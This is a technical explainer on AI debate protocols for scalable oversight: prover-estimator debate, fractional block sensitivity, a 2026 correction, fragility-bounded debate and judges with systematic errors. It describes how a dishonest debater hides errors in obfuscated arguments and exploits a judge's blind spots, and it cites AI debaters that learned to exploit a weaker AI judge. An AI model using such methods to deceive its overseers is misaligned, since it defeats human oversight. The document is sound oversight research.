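Before the first round, Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob states the probability that the true answer is yes. A trusted random device then draws yes with that probability and no otherwise, and Alice receives a small reward if the draw matches her answer.

Suppose the debate has reached the claim that a certain drug shortens colds, to which Bob earlier gave a probability of 0.6. Everyone has agreed that the claim counts as true if at least two of three trials were sound and found a benefit. The round has five steps:

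1. Alice says whether Bob's 0.6 is too low, too high or about right. She says it is too low.
2. She breaks the claim into subclaims, one for each trial.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim. He may let later estimates depend on the answers to earlier subclaims, but here he says 0.9 for each trial regardless of the others.
4. The random device draws an answer to each subclaim from Bob's probabilities. The agreed rule turns the three answers into 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it doesn't. Alice receives this result minus 0.6, multiplied by the weight of the round, and Bob loses the same amount.
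5. Alice picks the subclaim for which she thinks Bob's estimate is furthest off. The next round concerns only that subclaim, and tests Bob's 0.9.

Bob's three estimates imply that the drug works with probability 0.97, so Alice gains 0.37 times the weight on average for calling his old estimate of 0.6 too low. She would have lost that amount if she had called it too high, and received nothing if she had called it about right. This consistency reward depends on whether Alice predicts which way Bob will contradict himself, and it doesn't involve the judge. Bob can avoid giving her the reward by choosing new estimates that fit his old one, even if all of them are wrong.

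In the last round, the judge answers the remaining question, and this answer replaces the random result. A copy of Alice that has seen none of the debate supplies the evidence for the answer, so Alice can't fit the evidence to the path the debate took.

### One flaw among ten subclaims

Suppose Alice defends a false claim by splitting it into ten subclaims that must all be true. Exactly one is false, and neither debater has any idea which, so Bob gives each subclaim a 0.9 probability of being true. Alice's ten intervals for a large composite number had this form.

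He also has to avoid contradicting his view that the main claim is false. If he treated the ten subclaims as independent, his estimates would imply a 35 per cent chance that all ten are true, and Alice could collect the difference. So he makes each estimate depend on the earlier answers. The first subclaim is true with probability 9/10. If it is true, the second is true with probability 8/9, and so on. If the first nine are true, the tenth is certainly false. Before any answers are known, each subclaim still has a 9/10 probability of being true.

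Alice must now pick one subclaim. Nine times in ten she picks a true one, and Bob's estimate is too low by 0.1. If she called the estimate too low and the judge ruled on the subclaim immediately, she would gain 0.1 in those nine cases and lose 0.9 in the tenth, which averages to zero. Calling the estimate too high would also average to zero.

She can split the subclaim into ten again and hide the possible flaw equally well. Bob then gives each new subclaim a probability of 0.99. Whichever she picks, he would be off by 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100, and she would gain that amount. In the remaining case she would lose 0.99. Bob therefore breaks even on average under these rules without ever finding the flaw, whereas under recursive debate he would have found it in one debate out of 100 and lost the other 99.

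### How far small errors can carry

A dishonest Bob can use the same estimates against an honest Alice. Suppose the main claim and all ten subclaims are true. Bob denies the main claim outright and again says that exactly one subclaim is false, each equally likely to be the false one. He is completely wrong about the main claim but off by only 0.1 on any subclaim Alice can pick.

The protocol therefore needs a measure of how much small errors in the subclaims can distort the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, whatever estimates Bob gives,

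error in the probability implied for the claim ≤ ρ × (Bob's largest error on any one subclaim).

Each subclaim's true probability is 0 or 1, and Bob may correlate his errors across subclaims in any way. In the example with ten subclaims, errors of 0.1 each add up to 1, so ρ is 10. An argument that is less sensitive to small errors has a lower ρ. The measure equals fractional block sensitivity, which complexity theorists had already studied.

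If Alice's honest arguments are ρ-stable, Bob can shrink his error by at most a factor of ρ per round. The protocol cancels this advantage by increasing the weights by the same factor each round. Suppose ρ is 4 and the judge rules after five rounds of splitting. Bob begins by giving a true claim a probability of 0. The table assumes he hides this lie as well as he can, and shows the penalty for returning to the truth at each point.

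| Stage | Weight | Bob's remaining error | Cost of telling the truth now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 1/1,024 | 1 | 1/1,024 |
| Round 2 | 1/256 | 1/4 | 1/1,024 |
| Round 3 | 1/64 | 1/16 | 1/1,024 |
| Round 4 | 1/16 | 1/64 | 1/1,024 |
| Round 5 | 1/4 | 1/256 | 1/1,024 |
| Judge's ruling | 1 | 1/1,024 | 1/1,024 |

By lying, Bob avoids conceding the opening reward of 1/4,096 to an honest Alice, but he loses four times as much whether he corrects himself at once or waits for the judge. His best play is to be honest from the start, which gives Alice exactly 1/4,096. If the weights grew more slowly than ρ, he could keep shrinking his error until he lost almost nothing when the judge ruled.

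### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem has a half for each side. The half about an honest Alice, completeness, makes two assumptions. Her argument must be ρ-stable at every step, and she must be able to answer correctly every subclaim that could come up. If each assumption fails on at most a share γ of questions, then on at least 1 − 2γ of them a single honest strategy secures an expected payoff of

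1 / ρ^(d+1)

against any Bob, where d is the number of rounds of splitting. Bob's computing power makes no difference.

In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Irving stressed the second assumption. Without it, one could make every argument stable by rewriting the problem in an algebraic form that always provides plenty of independent evidence. But Alice might not be able to answer the subclaims in the rewritten version.

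The soundness half covers every Alice, honest or not, and requires neither assumption. For any strategy she uses and any tolerance η above zero, there is a Bob who keeps her average payoff below

(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η.

This Bob is a circuit that may consult Alice's strategy at any gate. Up to a constant factor, he needs at most q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η² gates, where q is the number of subclaims per round and n is the length of the question.

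If Alice is wrong on a tenth of the questions, she can therefore expect little more than 0.9/ρ^(d+1) against the right Bob, while honesty would bring her close to 1/ρ^(d+1). By the equilibrium theorem, which rests on this difference, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly in every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium in which she leads. If ε is 0.01, she answers more than 95 per cent correctly.

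In the proof, two of the five parts allow for questions on which the assumptions fail, one for Bob's tolerance, and two for debaters who play slightly below their best. All five must be small compared with 1/ρ^(d+1), or they would hide the advantage of being right.

### Estimates that Alice can't tell from the truth

Soundness requires Bob to give probabilities for subclaims he can't solve, but these need only be good enough that Alice can't exploit their errors. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020) defines a standard of this kind. Suppose a predictor gives each person a probability of falling ill. Each test takes a person and an outcome, which is either the real one or a random draw from the predictor's probability. The predictor meets the standard for a set of tests if none of them responds much differently to real outcomes than to drawn ones.

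Such a predictor may contain very little information. If nothing the tests can compute helps predict who falls ill, the predictor can pass them by giving everyone the average rate. Bob's 0.9 for each of ten subclaims works for the same reason.

The tests that matter for Bob are those that can be built from Alice's strategy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct his estimates by first treating every pattern of answers as equally likely (ten subclaims have 1,024 patterns). They then look for a test that separates his estimates from the truth, adjust the estimates so that the test separates them less well, and look for another. Suppose Alice tends to pick even-numbered intervals, and the subclaims about these are true 95 per cent of the time, but Bob says 90. She can gain by calling his estimates too low until an adjustment raises them to 95.

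The adjustments follow a method called online gradient descent. A standard theorem limits the number of adjustments needed, and this limit depends on the number of answer patterns and the accuracy required, but not on how hard the subclaims are. Once no test has much of an advantage, Alice gains almost nothing on average by calling "too low" or "too high". That leaves only the opening reward, which she can collect only about as often as her answers are right.

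Nobody can carry out this construction on hard problems, because each adjustment uses the true answers, which may take exponential time to compute. The construction proves that a reasonably small Bob exists, but training him requires a different method. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small language models in the two roles and did not get truthful reasoning from them.

Alice has to lead and Bob has to follow because each adjustment in the construction removes an advantage that one particular Alice has, and another Alice might notice a pattern that the first one missed. Bob may still be badly wrong on a particular question, as long as Alice can't predict in which direction.

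One reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. In the example with ten subclaims, she could avoid the false one every time, call Bob's 0.9 too low and collect 0.1 times the weight without risk. Irving answered that the proof relies on Bob knowing what Alice knows. This assumption is reasonable if the debaters are copies of the same model, or similar models, and Bob can see Alice's thoughts or the material she works from. So an honest Bob must be as good as Alice at guessing where the error might be, but he doesn't have to find it.

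### How thin the margin is

With ρ = 4 and five rounds, an honest Alice is guaranteed a payoff of 1/4,096, or about 0.00024. The judge's ruling in a single debate can move the payoff by as much as 1. If Alice answers 90 per cent of questions correctly instead of all of them, her guaranteed advantage shrinks by only about 1/41,000, and training would have to detect this difference.

The margin is still better than in recursive debate. With ten subclaims in each of five rounds, the argument has 100,000 parts, and if Bob chose among them at random, he would find a single flaw once in 100,000 debates. The assured payoff is about 24 times that probability. The payoff depends on ρ, which can be much smaller than the number of subclaims.

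Bob needs a lot of computation to do this, because his tolerance has to be small compared with Alice's margin. For ε = 0.01, the proof sets the tolerance at a hundredth of 1/4,096, or 1/409,600. The number of gates he needs grows with the inverse square of the tolerance, so halving the tolerance means he needs four times as many. With ten subclaims per round, the bound comes to more than 10^22 gates for each bit of the question, before constant factors.

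The proof shows that this size is enough, but a much smaller Bob might also be enough. The bound rises steeply as the debate grows. An eleventh subclaim makes it nearly nine times as large, because Bob has to represent a probability for every pattern of answers. A sixth round makes it about 23 times as large, mostly because Alice's margin falls to a quarter of its previous value and Bob's tolerance must shrink with it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore keep the number of subclaims fixed as the questions get longer.

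### The 2026 correction

The main theorem in the first version of the paper did not hold because of how the paper defined stability. The definition used conditional probabilities, which are Bob's estimates for each subclaim given the answers to the earlier ones. It measured how far the conclusion could move if all these estimates were nearly right for every possible set of earlier answers.

This leaves out the case where Bob links his errors. Suppose the three trials were all sound and found a benefit. If Bob gives each a 10 per cent chance of failing, independently, at least two fail with probability 2.8 per cent. But he could instead give a 15 per cent chance that exactly two trials fail, with each pair equally likely. Each trial still fails with probability 10 per cent, but the conclusion is now wrong 15 per cent of the time.

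The old definition excluded these estimates because some of the conditional probabilities are far off. If the first trial fails, Bob puts the chance that the second also fails at one half. But the first trial fails in only a tenth of the random draws, so Alice can't gain much from this error. The definition made the three-trial argument look sturdier than it is against a Bob who can link his errors.

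The corrected definition uses Bob's overall error on each subclaim and lets the errors depend on each other in any way. Under this definition, the three trials have a ρ of 1.5. Any argument whose subclaims could overturn its conclusion has a ρ of at least 1, because Bob can always assign a 10 per cent chance to all the relevant subclaims failing together. He is then off by 0.1 on each of them and by at least 0.1 on the conclusion.

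The first version required errors to shrink on the way up the argument, with ρ below 1. In their 2025 post, Brown-Cohen and Irving explained the condition by saying that someone who gave each subclaim a 90 per cent probability should give the main claim, say, 95 per cent. The corrected theorem lets errors grow by a factor of ρ per round and makes the rewards grow at the same rate. An argument with a high ρ is therefore allowed in principle, but it leaves Alice a smaller margin and requires a larger Bob.

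### True arguments that fail the test

Barnes objected in 2025 that the protocol fails on many true arguments. The first definition excluded any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof in which every step must be correct. She concluded that the new protocol did not solve the examples in her original post with Christiano, and that it should not change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. She was still impressed by the technical work.

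The correction replaces this exclusion with a large cut in the honest debater's reward. Suppose an honest Alice has an argument with ten steps in each of five rounds, all of which must be true. If the weights grow by a factor of 4, as before, Bob can divide his error by 10 in every round and still be consistent. By the time the judge rules, he is off by only 1/100,000. Alice's reward equals that error, and is about a twenty-fourth of what a stable argument would have guaranteed her. If Bob's tolerance is 1/80,000 or looser, the theorem no longer rules out that Alice could get the same reward by lying.

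Making the weights grow by a factor of 10 restores Alice's guarantee but lowers it to one in a million. Bob would need to be about 60,000 times as large to keep the same share of correct answers. Splitting the argument more finely doesn't help either. If Alice repeatedly halves a proof of about a million steps, each split has a ρ of 2, and her assured payoff after 20 rounds is about one in two million. A judge who checked one random step of a proof with a single error would catch the error about once in a million tries.

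Brown-Cohen and Irving answer that the protocol's usefulness depends on stability but its safety doesn't. The soundness half of the theorem doesn't require Alice's argument to be stable, so she can't profit from a lie by choosing a fragile argument for it. When the truth has only fragile arguments, debate doesn't reward true answers, but it doesn't reward false ones either. Alice's average payoff would then fall below the known threshold, so developers could see that training had not worked.

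The threshold in this last check is informative only if Bob is close to his best response, because a lying Alice can also earn a high payoff against a badly trained Bob. The reply is also a concession of Barnes's main point, since her problem was always about completeness.

One reason to reject fragile arguments, which Chen and colleagues give, is that people make mistakes, so a result that changes when a few of their answers change isn't very meaningful. They suggest making such results more robust by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This corrects for mistakes by the judge, but it helps less when one step of the argument is actually false, because the conclusion still depends on that step even if ten people all judge it correctly. A mathematical proof is fragile in this sense however carefully people check it.

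How much the restriction matters depends on how often true claims have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving proved that, under their first definition, an argument has a stable version whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support each basic judgement. The judge would have to know that the evidence is independent, and Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether people can tell. For example, three trials of a drug are weaker evidence than they look if all three used the same faulty test.

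Some knowledge may not come with independent evidence. Jacob Pfau, another participant in the discussion, suggested testing debaters on whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, when they can see the proof and the judge can't. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau found it unclear what independent evidence for that would look like. Barnes pointed to Christiano's example of a system that has learned to translate without supervision. Such a system may know what a sentence means without having a short, stable argument for it.

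She also thought that the important question was how quickly the judge gains evidence about which debater is dishonest as the debate moves through the argument, not stability alone. A fragile argument can be acceptable if it is short, and a long one can be acceptable if it is stable.

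## How fragile an argument may be before the guarantee fails

In October 2026, Li and colleagues quantified the trade-off that Barnes described between an argument's length and its fragility. In their protocol, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d, where d is the number of rounds and ρ measures fragility, as in prover-estimator debate. They also proved that no protocol can do much better if the judge is a black box.

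### One round

Suppose an AI system has done a research project in the social sciences, and Alice defends its claim that a certain statistical assumption is justified. Everyone has agreed that the assumption is justified if most of the 99 published papers on it are correct and support it. A round then has three steps:

1. Alice splits the claim into 99 subclaims, one for each paper, and says which are true and which are false. If her answers don't add up to the answer she gave for the main claim, she loses at once.
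2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If the result is above a limit ρ that everyone agreed on before the debate, she loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob draws one subclaim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation. The next round concerns only that subclaim, and Alice has to defend the answer she gave for it.

After d rounds, the judge answers the question that remains. Alice wins if her answer matches the judge's, and Bob wins if it doesn't.

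In the debate about primes, Bob had to know which of Alice's counts was false. Here he only has to understand how the subclaims support the conclusion, and he doesn't need an opinion about any particular paper.

### How well an error can hide

A smaller example shows what Bob calculates. Alice claims that a pharmacy's pills shorten colds. Her claim is true if the pills contain the advertised drug and at least two of three trials found that the drug works. She says all four subclaims are true.

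A set of subclaims is sensitive if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse the conclusion. The smallest sensitive sets here are the subclaim about the pills' contents, on its own, and the subclaims about any two of the trials.

Fractional block sensitivity is the solution to a linear program, which is a problem of making a sum as large or as small as possible within linear limits. This one gives each sensitive set B a weight w_B of zero or more:

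maximise the sum of all w_B, where for each subclaim the weights of the sets that contain it sum to at most 1.

The best solution gives the contents a weight of 1 and each of the three pairs of trials a weight of 1/2, for a total of 2.5. Each trial belongs to two pairs, so it carries exactly the permitted weight of 1.

A second program, called the dual, gives a weight t_i of zero or more to each subclaim instead:

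minimise the sum of all t_i, where for each sensitive set the weights of its members sum to at least 1.

Its best solution gives the contents a weight of 1 and each trial a weight of 1/2, for a total of 2.5 again. By a standard theorem, the two programs always have the same optimum, so ρ is 2.5 for this argument.

The two programs describe a game of hide-and-seek. Dividing the first set of weights by 2.5 gives the probabilities for hiding an error at random. The contents are false with probability 0.4, and both trials in any given pair are false with probability 0.2. The conclusion is then always wrong, but each subclaim is wrong only 40 per cent of the time, so no search method can find an error more often.

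Dividing the second set of weights by 2.5 gives the probabilities for Bob's search, 0.4 for the contents and 0.2 for each trial. He finds an error 40 per cent of the time if either the contents or two of the trials are false. If he gave all four subclaims equal probability, he would check the contents only 25 per cent of the time. The robustness condition that Chen and colleagues use for a single prover corresponds to equal weights.

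Scott Aaronson's *Quantum Certificate Complexity* earlier studied essentially the same quantity as a checking problem. A verifier receives a claimed input and can look up parts of the actual one. It must always accept if the two are the same, and must reject at least half the time if they would lead to different results. Bob checks Alice's claimed answers against the true ones in the same way.

Complexity theorists also use a simpler measure, block sensitivity, which is the largest number of sensitive sets that don't overlap. It can badly understate how hard an error is to find. Suppose Alice claims that no guest at a party of 100 knows all the others, and supports this by saying that no two guests know each other. Her conclusion is wrong only if some guest knows the other 99. Any two such guests would also know each other, so the sensitive sets always overlap and the block sensitivity is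 1. But Bob may have to find one of 99 false answers among 4,950 pairs, and ρ is 50. *On Block Sensitivity and Fractional Block Sensitivity* (Ambainis, Prūsis and Vihrovs, 2018) uses a more elaborate example of this kind to show how far apart the two measures can be.

### Majority votes and chains of steps

In the example of the 99 papers, suppose Alice says that 66 support the assumption. A majority needs 50, so the conclusion is wrong only if at least 17 of the 66 don't support it. Bob picks one of the 66 uniformly at random. He ignores the other 33 because an error there would only strengthen Alice's conclusion. If she is lying about the conclusion, he finds a false answer with probability at least 17/66, so ρ is 66/17, about 3.9.

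Li and colleagues leave out the rounding. If two thirds of the papers support a claim, at least a sixth of all papers must be wrong to remove the majority. That sixth is a quarter of the supporting papers, so ρ is 4 and a random draw catches the lie one time in four.

If Alice instead says that 50 of the 99 papers support her, one false answer is enough to overturn the conclusion, so Bob has to check all 50 to be sure.

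| Papers Alice counts as support | False answers needed to overturn the majority | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 |
| 60 | 11 | 5.5 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 |

The limit on ρ forces a dishonest Alice to give many false answers. If 49 papers really support the assumption, then without a limit she could create a majority by changing one answer, which Bob would find once in 50 draws. With a limit of 4, she has to count at least 66 papers as supporting it, so she must give at least 17 false answers.

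When every subclaim has to be true, as in a proof, ρ equals the number of subclaims, because the error could be in any of them. A proof with 99 steps has a ρ of 99, while a unanimous vote of 99 papers has a ρ of about 2.

The value also depends on which answer Alice defends. If she says the proof is wrong and names one faulty step, her conclusion depends only on that step. Then ρ is 1, and Bob picks the step she named. In this protocol, it can therefore be easy to argue that a long proof fails and very hard to argue that it holds.

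Alice's ten intervals for a large composite number have a ρ of 10, so under a limit of 4 she loses as soon as she presents them. She would also lose with the same intervals if the number were prime, so an honest Alice has to find another argument, such as a primality test that she can split in a less fragile way.

### From one round to a whole debate

The proof that Bob catches false claims often enough traces one wrong answer through the rounds. Suppose Alice's answer to the current claim is wrong, but her split passes both checks. Let B be the set of subclaims she answered wrongly.

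If all her answers to the subclaims were right, the agreed rule would give the right answer to the main claim instead of her wrong one. Correcting her wrong answers, those to the subclaims in B, would therefore reverse the conclusion. This makes B a sensitive set, so the second program guarantees that the weights of its members sum to at least 1. The weights of all the subclaims sum to at most ρ, and Bob picks each subclaim with probability equal to its weight divided by that sum. So the subclaim he picks belongs to B with probability at least 1/ρ.

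If it does, Alice starts the next round with another false answer to defend, and the same reasoning applies. Over d rounds, the probability that Bob follows the lie all the way to the judge is at least

(1/ρ) × (1/ρ) × … × (1/ρ) = ρ^(−d).

If Alice fails a check along the way, she loses sooner. The proof holds however much computing power she has, and Bob doesn't have to know the answer to any subclaim.

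With ρ = 4 and five rounds, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1 in 1,024. If each round has 99 subclaims, the full tree has 99^5 endings, or about 9.5 billion.

### Why the debate must be repeated

A single debate of this kind is therefore almost useless as a test, because Alice could win up to 1,023 times in 1,024 with a false claim. The judge has to run the debate many times, with a new random draw each time, and reject the claim if Alice loses even once. One loss is enough because an honest Alice with a sturdy argument never loses, provided the judge's answers are right.

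After 1,024 debates, Bob has at least a 63 per cent chance of having caught a false claim. He needs about 3,070 debates to raise that to 95 per cent, 4,700 to reach 99 per cent, and 14,100 to bring the chance of failure below one in a million. In general, for questions of length n, on the order of ρ^d log n debates are enough to make the chance of failure tiny.

Each debate ends with one question to the judge, but people only have to answer the disputed questions, because Bob can concede whenever Alice's last answer matches his own prediction of the judge's answer. Alice gives 99 answers in each of five rounds, or about 1.5 million answers over 3,070 debates. Li and colleagues note that doubly-efficient debate could settle the same claim with a single question to the judge, but the debaters would have to work through all 9.5 billion endings.

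How fragile an argument may be thus depends on how many debates one is willing to run. This table shows ρ^d, which is the average number of debates until Bob catches a lie in the worst case:

| Limit on ρ | One round | Three rounds | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| 4 | 4 | 64 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 50 | 50 | 125,000 | 312.5 million |

A very fragile argument that lasts only one round takes less work to check than a sturdy one that lasts five. As in prover-estimator debate, cutting a fragile argument into smaller steps doesn't help.

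### Whether honesty is a dominant strategy

Li and colleagues call honest play a dominant strategy for both debaters, which would mean that neither can do better by playing another way, whatever the opponent does.

Alice's side meets this definition if her claim is true and she has a sturdy argument whose subclaims she can all answer. She then wins every debate against any Bob, so no other strategy can do better. A dishonest Bob can't invent an objection, because he has to show weights that sum to more than ρ, and anyone can check them.

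If Alice has a true claim but no sturdy argument, honesty is no longer dominant. Suppose the limit is 4 and 55 of the 99 papers support the assumption. If Alice honestly counts 55, she loses at once, because ρ is 9.2, which is above the limit. If she falsely counts 11 more, she passes the check. In a one-round debate, Bob then has a one in six chance of drawing one of the 11, so she wins five debates in six by supporting a true conclusion with false evidence. Over twenty repetitions, Bob would catch her with 97 per cent probability, but she would still do no worse than by being honest.

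Bob's random draw isn't dominant in a single debate either. If he knows that one of the papers Alice counted is fraudulent, he can win a one-round debate for certain by choosing that paper, while the prescribed draw might catch her only one time in four. The draw is instead a security strategy, meaning it has the best worst-case result when Bob can't tell which subclaims are false.

With enough repetition, the random draw is close to a dominant strategy. If 4,700 debates give Bob a 99 per cent chance of winning, no other plan can improve his chances by more than one percentage point. But if Bob knew where the error was, he would need only one debate. He can also follow his suspicions in half the debates and use the random draw in the other half. Even if all his suspicions are wrong, he then needs only about twice as many debates for the same guarantee.

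Even without strict dominance, this guarantee is stronger than that of prover-estimator debate. Bob has one plan that works against any strategy Alice uses, on each individual question, so he doesn't have to adapt when she changes tactics. Li and colleagues expect this to make training much more stable, though they did not train any debaters.

Bob may also need far less computation. With ten subclaims in each round, the prover-estimator proof allows him more than 10^22 gates for each bit of the question, whereas his linear program now involves at most 1,023 sensitive sets. That number doubles with each extra subclaim and could reach about 6 × 10^29 for 99 subclaims, so Bob then needs a rule with a shortcut. A majority vote has one because all the papers that Alice counts as support get the same weight.

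The stronger guarantee doesn't make errors much easier to detect. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, prover-estimator debate guarantees an honest Alice a payoff of 1/4,096, and the new protocol catches a lie once in 1,024 debates. Each extra round divides both figures by ρ.

### Why other protocols can't do much better

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' July 2026 revision of their prover-estimator paper left open whether debate needs sturdy arguments. The October paper shows that it does, if the only way to learn about the judge's answers is to ask for them.

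For this proof, Li and colleagues let an honest Bob work together with the judge as a single checker. The checker sees Alice's whole tree of subclaims and can talk to her for as long as it likes. It may put m questions to the human-judgement oracle and choose each one in light of the earlier answers. Each split in the tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and no question appears at more than one ending. (If every ending asked the same question, one answer would settle the claim.) To be right with probability at least 1 − ε, whether the claim is true or false, the checker needs

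m ≥ (1 − 2ε) × ρ^d

questions. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, 95 per cent reliability takes at least 922 questions. The protocol needs about 3,070 debates with one question each, so a better one could reduce the number by a factor of about three at most.

The proof starts with an oracle for which Alice's claim is true, and hides errors in the tree by the method from the first linear program. It picks a sensitive set of subclaims at the top, then one below each of those subclaims, and so on down to the endings. At each level, each subclaim is wrong at most 1/ρ of the time. Each question at the bottom therefore has a wrong answer at most ρ^(−d) of the time, although the main claim is always false.

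A checker that makes m queries will hit such an error with probability at most m × ρ^(−d), averaged over the ways of hiding it, so this bound must hold for at least one of those ways. Changing the oracle's answers in the places where that way hides the error makes the claim false, but the checker gets the same answers as before unless it queries one of those places. If it makes 100 queries when ρ^d is 1,024, it detects the change less than 10 per cent of the time.

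The count m includes both the questions that people answer and those that Bob answers from his own knowledge of human judgement. Doubly-efficient debate therefore doesn't contradict the theorem. Its judge asks at most one question, but Bob has already gone through the whole computation. The theorem also concerns one given tree at a time, so Alice may still save everyone work by finding a less fragile argument for the same claim.

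Protocols with a single prover face a similar limit. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such protocol can handle every computation that consults an oracle. Their reason resembles the case of the 99-step proof. If the result depends on every oracle answer, the verifier has to check them all.

### Ways past the limit

Li and colleagues suggest using Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice. In their protocol he contributes only arithmetic and random draws, however much he knows about the subject. He might instead be able to exploit the limits on what Alice can compute. The earlier idea of having her solve a related problem was meant to do this, but nobody has made it work in general.

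A list of open problems from UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, includes the question of whether a new protocol could restore counterarguments and cross-examination without also allowing obfuscated arguments again. Prover-estimator debate has neither counterarguments nor cross-examination, and the October protocol doesn't add them back. Bob can object to the shape of an argument or pick a part of it, but he can't make his own argument.

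Another option is to stop treating the judge as a closed box. Chen and colleagues show that if the oracle's answers follow a polynomial of low degree, the verifier needs to ask it only one question, even when a single wrong answer would change the result. The prover first commits to polynomials that record all the questions in the computation and all the answers she claims. The verifier then picks a point at random and asks the oracle for its value there. This test works because two different polynomials of degree D agree at no more than D points, just as two different straight lines cross at most once. For a computation with a million gates and an oracle of degree 1,000, false answers match the true ones at no more than a billion points. If the verifier chooses among 2^128 points, false answers pass less than once in 10^29 attempts. The guarantee holds only against provers with limited computing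 power.

A random point almost never corresponds to a real question, so the verifier needs an oracle that also has values between the questions. A mathematical formula can supply these values for a database, but a person has no answer to something halfway between a question about a contract and a question about caffeine. Chen and colleagues see their result as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn. If such a model replaced people, the protocol would verify that a result follows from the model's answers, including its mistaken ones.

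Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest keeping fragile steps out of the debate instead. In what they describe as the optimistic case, all relevant arguments are either precise, like mathematical proofs, or based on many pieces of noisy evidence, like much of science. Debaters could then prove the mathematical subclaims in Lean, where a computer checks every step, and debate only the rest. But contracts belong to neither group, because one misplaced comma can matter and no proof assistant can decide whether a passage means what the parties intended.

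## An opponent who knows where the judge errs

Whoever decides what a passage in a contract means can be wrong. No theorem on debate covers this case by itself, because each one either assumes a judge who never errs or takes people's judgements "as defining what is correct" (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026, *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*).

If most people would misread a clause in the same way, the misreading is the correct answer under this definition, and an honest debater has to defend it. The theorems show that a short debate can reproduce the result of consulting people at much greater length. Whether that result is right depends on a further assumption about people, which *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists separately as "good human input".

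### A wrong ruling in the smallest debate

In the example with two openings and two replies, honest Alice won by opening with a1, because the judge ruled for her whatever Bob replied. Suppose the judge now makes a mistake and rules for Bob after a1 and b2:

| | Bob replies b1 | Bob replies b2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice opens a1 | Alice wins | Bob wins (by mistake) |
| Alice opens a2 | Alice wins | Bob wins |

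Bob, who is defending the false answer, can now win by replying b2 to whatever Alice says. Only one ruling in four has changed, but the value of the game for Alice has fallen from +1 to −1. If Bob doesn't know about the mistake and picks his reply by coin toss, he beats a1 only half the time, so Alice's average payoff is 0. The judge is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from what Bob knows.

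Alice can also use knowledge of where the judge errs. If she had a third opening, a3, after which the judge ruled for her whatever Bob replied, she would choose it and win. The judge's mistakes therefore defeat a true claim only if they leave Bob a winning reply to every argument for it. But Alice can successfully defend a false claim if she has just one opening after which the judge wrongly rejects all of Bob's replies.

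Repeating the debate removes random mistakes, but a judge with a systematic error makes the same mistake every time. Irving gives an example of such an error from AI safety, where many organisations plan to use methods like debate to oversee automated research: "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work".

Debaters can discover a judge's errors without being told about them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which AI debaters trained with a weaker AI judge became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge.

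### How much good replies can repair

Two calculations with invented numbers illustrate how a small error rate can matter a great deal, and when honest replies make up for it.

Suppose the judge has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly accepting any false statement, independently of the others, and a liar can choose among 100 false statements. The chance that the judge would accept at least one of them is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. A liar who knows which statements the judge would accept therefore succeeds about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for a liar who picks at random.

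In another case, the judge is much worse at first hearing and finds all 100 lies convincing, but the honest debater gets ten replies to each. Each reply has a 1/2 chance of failing to persuade the judge, independently of the others. A lie survives only if all ten replies fail, which has probability 1/1,024. The chance that at least one of the 100 lies survives is then 1 − (1,023/1,024)^100, or about 9 per cent.

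This improvement depends on the replies failing independently. Suppose that for one lie in 100 the judge has a blind spot that makes all ten replies fail, and that for the other lies the replies fail independently as before. Any single reply still fails about half the time (50.5 per cent instead of 50), so testing single replies would hardly reveal the difference. But the liar's chance of success rises from 9 per cent to 67 per cent.

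| Replies to each lie | Chance that a given lie survives | Chance that at least one of 100 survives |
|---|---|---|
| None, and the judge accepts one lie in 100 | 1% | 63% |
| Ten that fail independently | 0.1% | 9% |
| Ten, with a blind spot for one lie in 100 | 1.1% | 67% |
| Ten that always fail together | 50% | Almost 100% |

With the blind spot, even unlimited replies would leave the liar a 63 per cent chance of winning. If the replies always fail together, ten help no more than one. The hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one therefore depends on whether the judge can misunderstand one refutation and still understand the next.

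### Letting Bob overwrite the judge

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposed a way to build the judge's mistakes into the rules. He starts with the long procedure that debate is meant to shorten. That procedure would have to be safe despite human errors, which means asking enough people to average out random mistakes and asking different questions to get around systematic ones. Irving thinks this is a lot to require. In practice, developers are more likely to have a procedure that would work if people made no mistakes, or only random ones.

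He therefore also assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, weighted by how often each question comes up, and that nobody knows which questions those are. If someone did know, the errors would need some other remedy.

Alice tries to convince the judge that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Bob also chooses a rule R that marks at most a fraction ε of questions. Whenever the judge is asked a marked question, Bob may replace the judge's answer with any other. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that still works when the judge errs on that fraction of questions.

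Suppose there are 1,000 equally common questions and ε is 1 per cent, so Bob can overwrite ten answers. In the debate about 99 papers, he can overturn a majority of 55, which takes six reversals, but not a majority of 66, which takes 17. He can also break a proof with 99 necessary steps, which takes only one.

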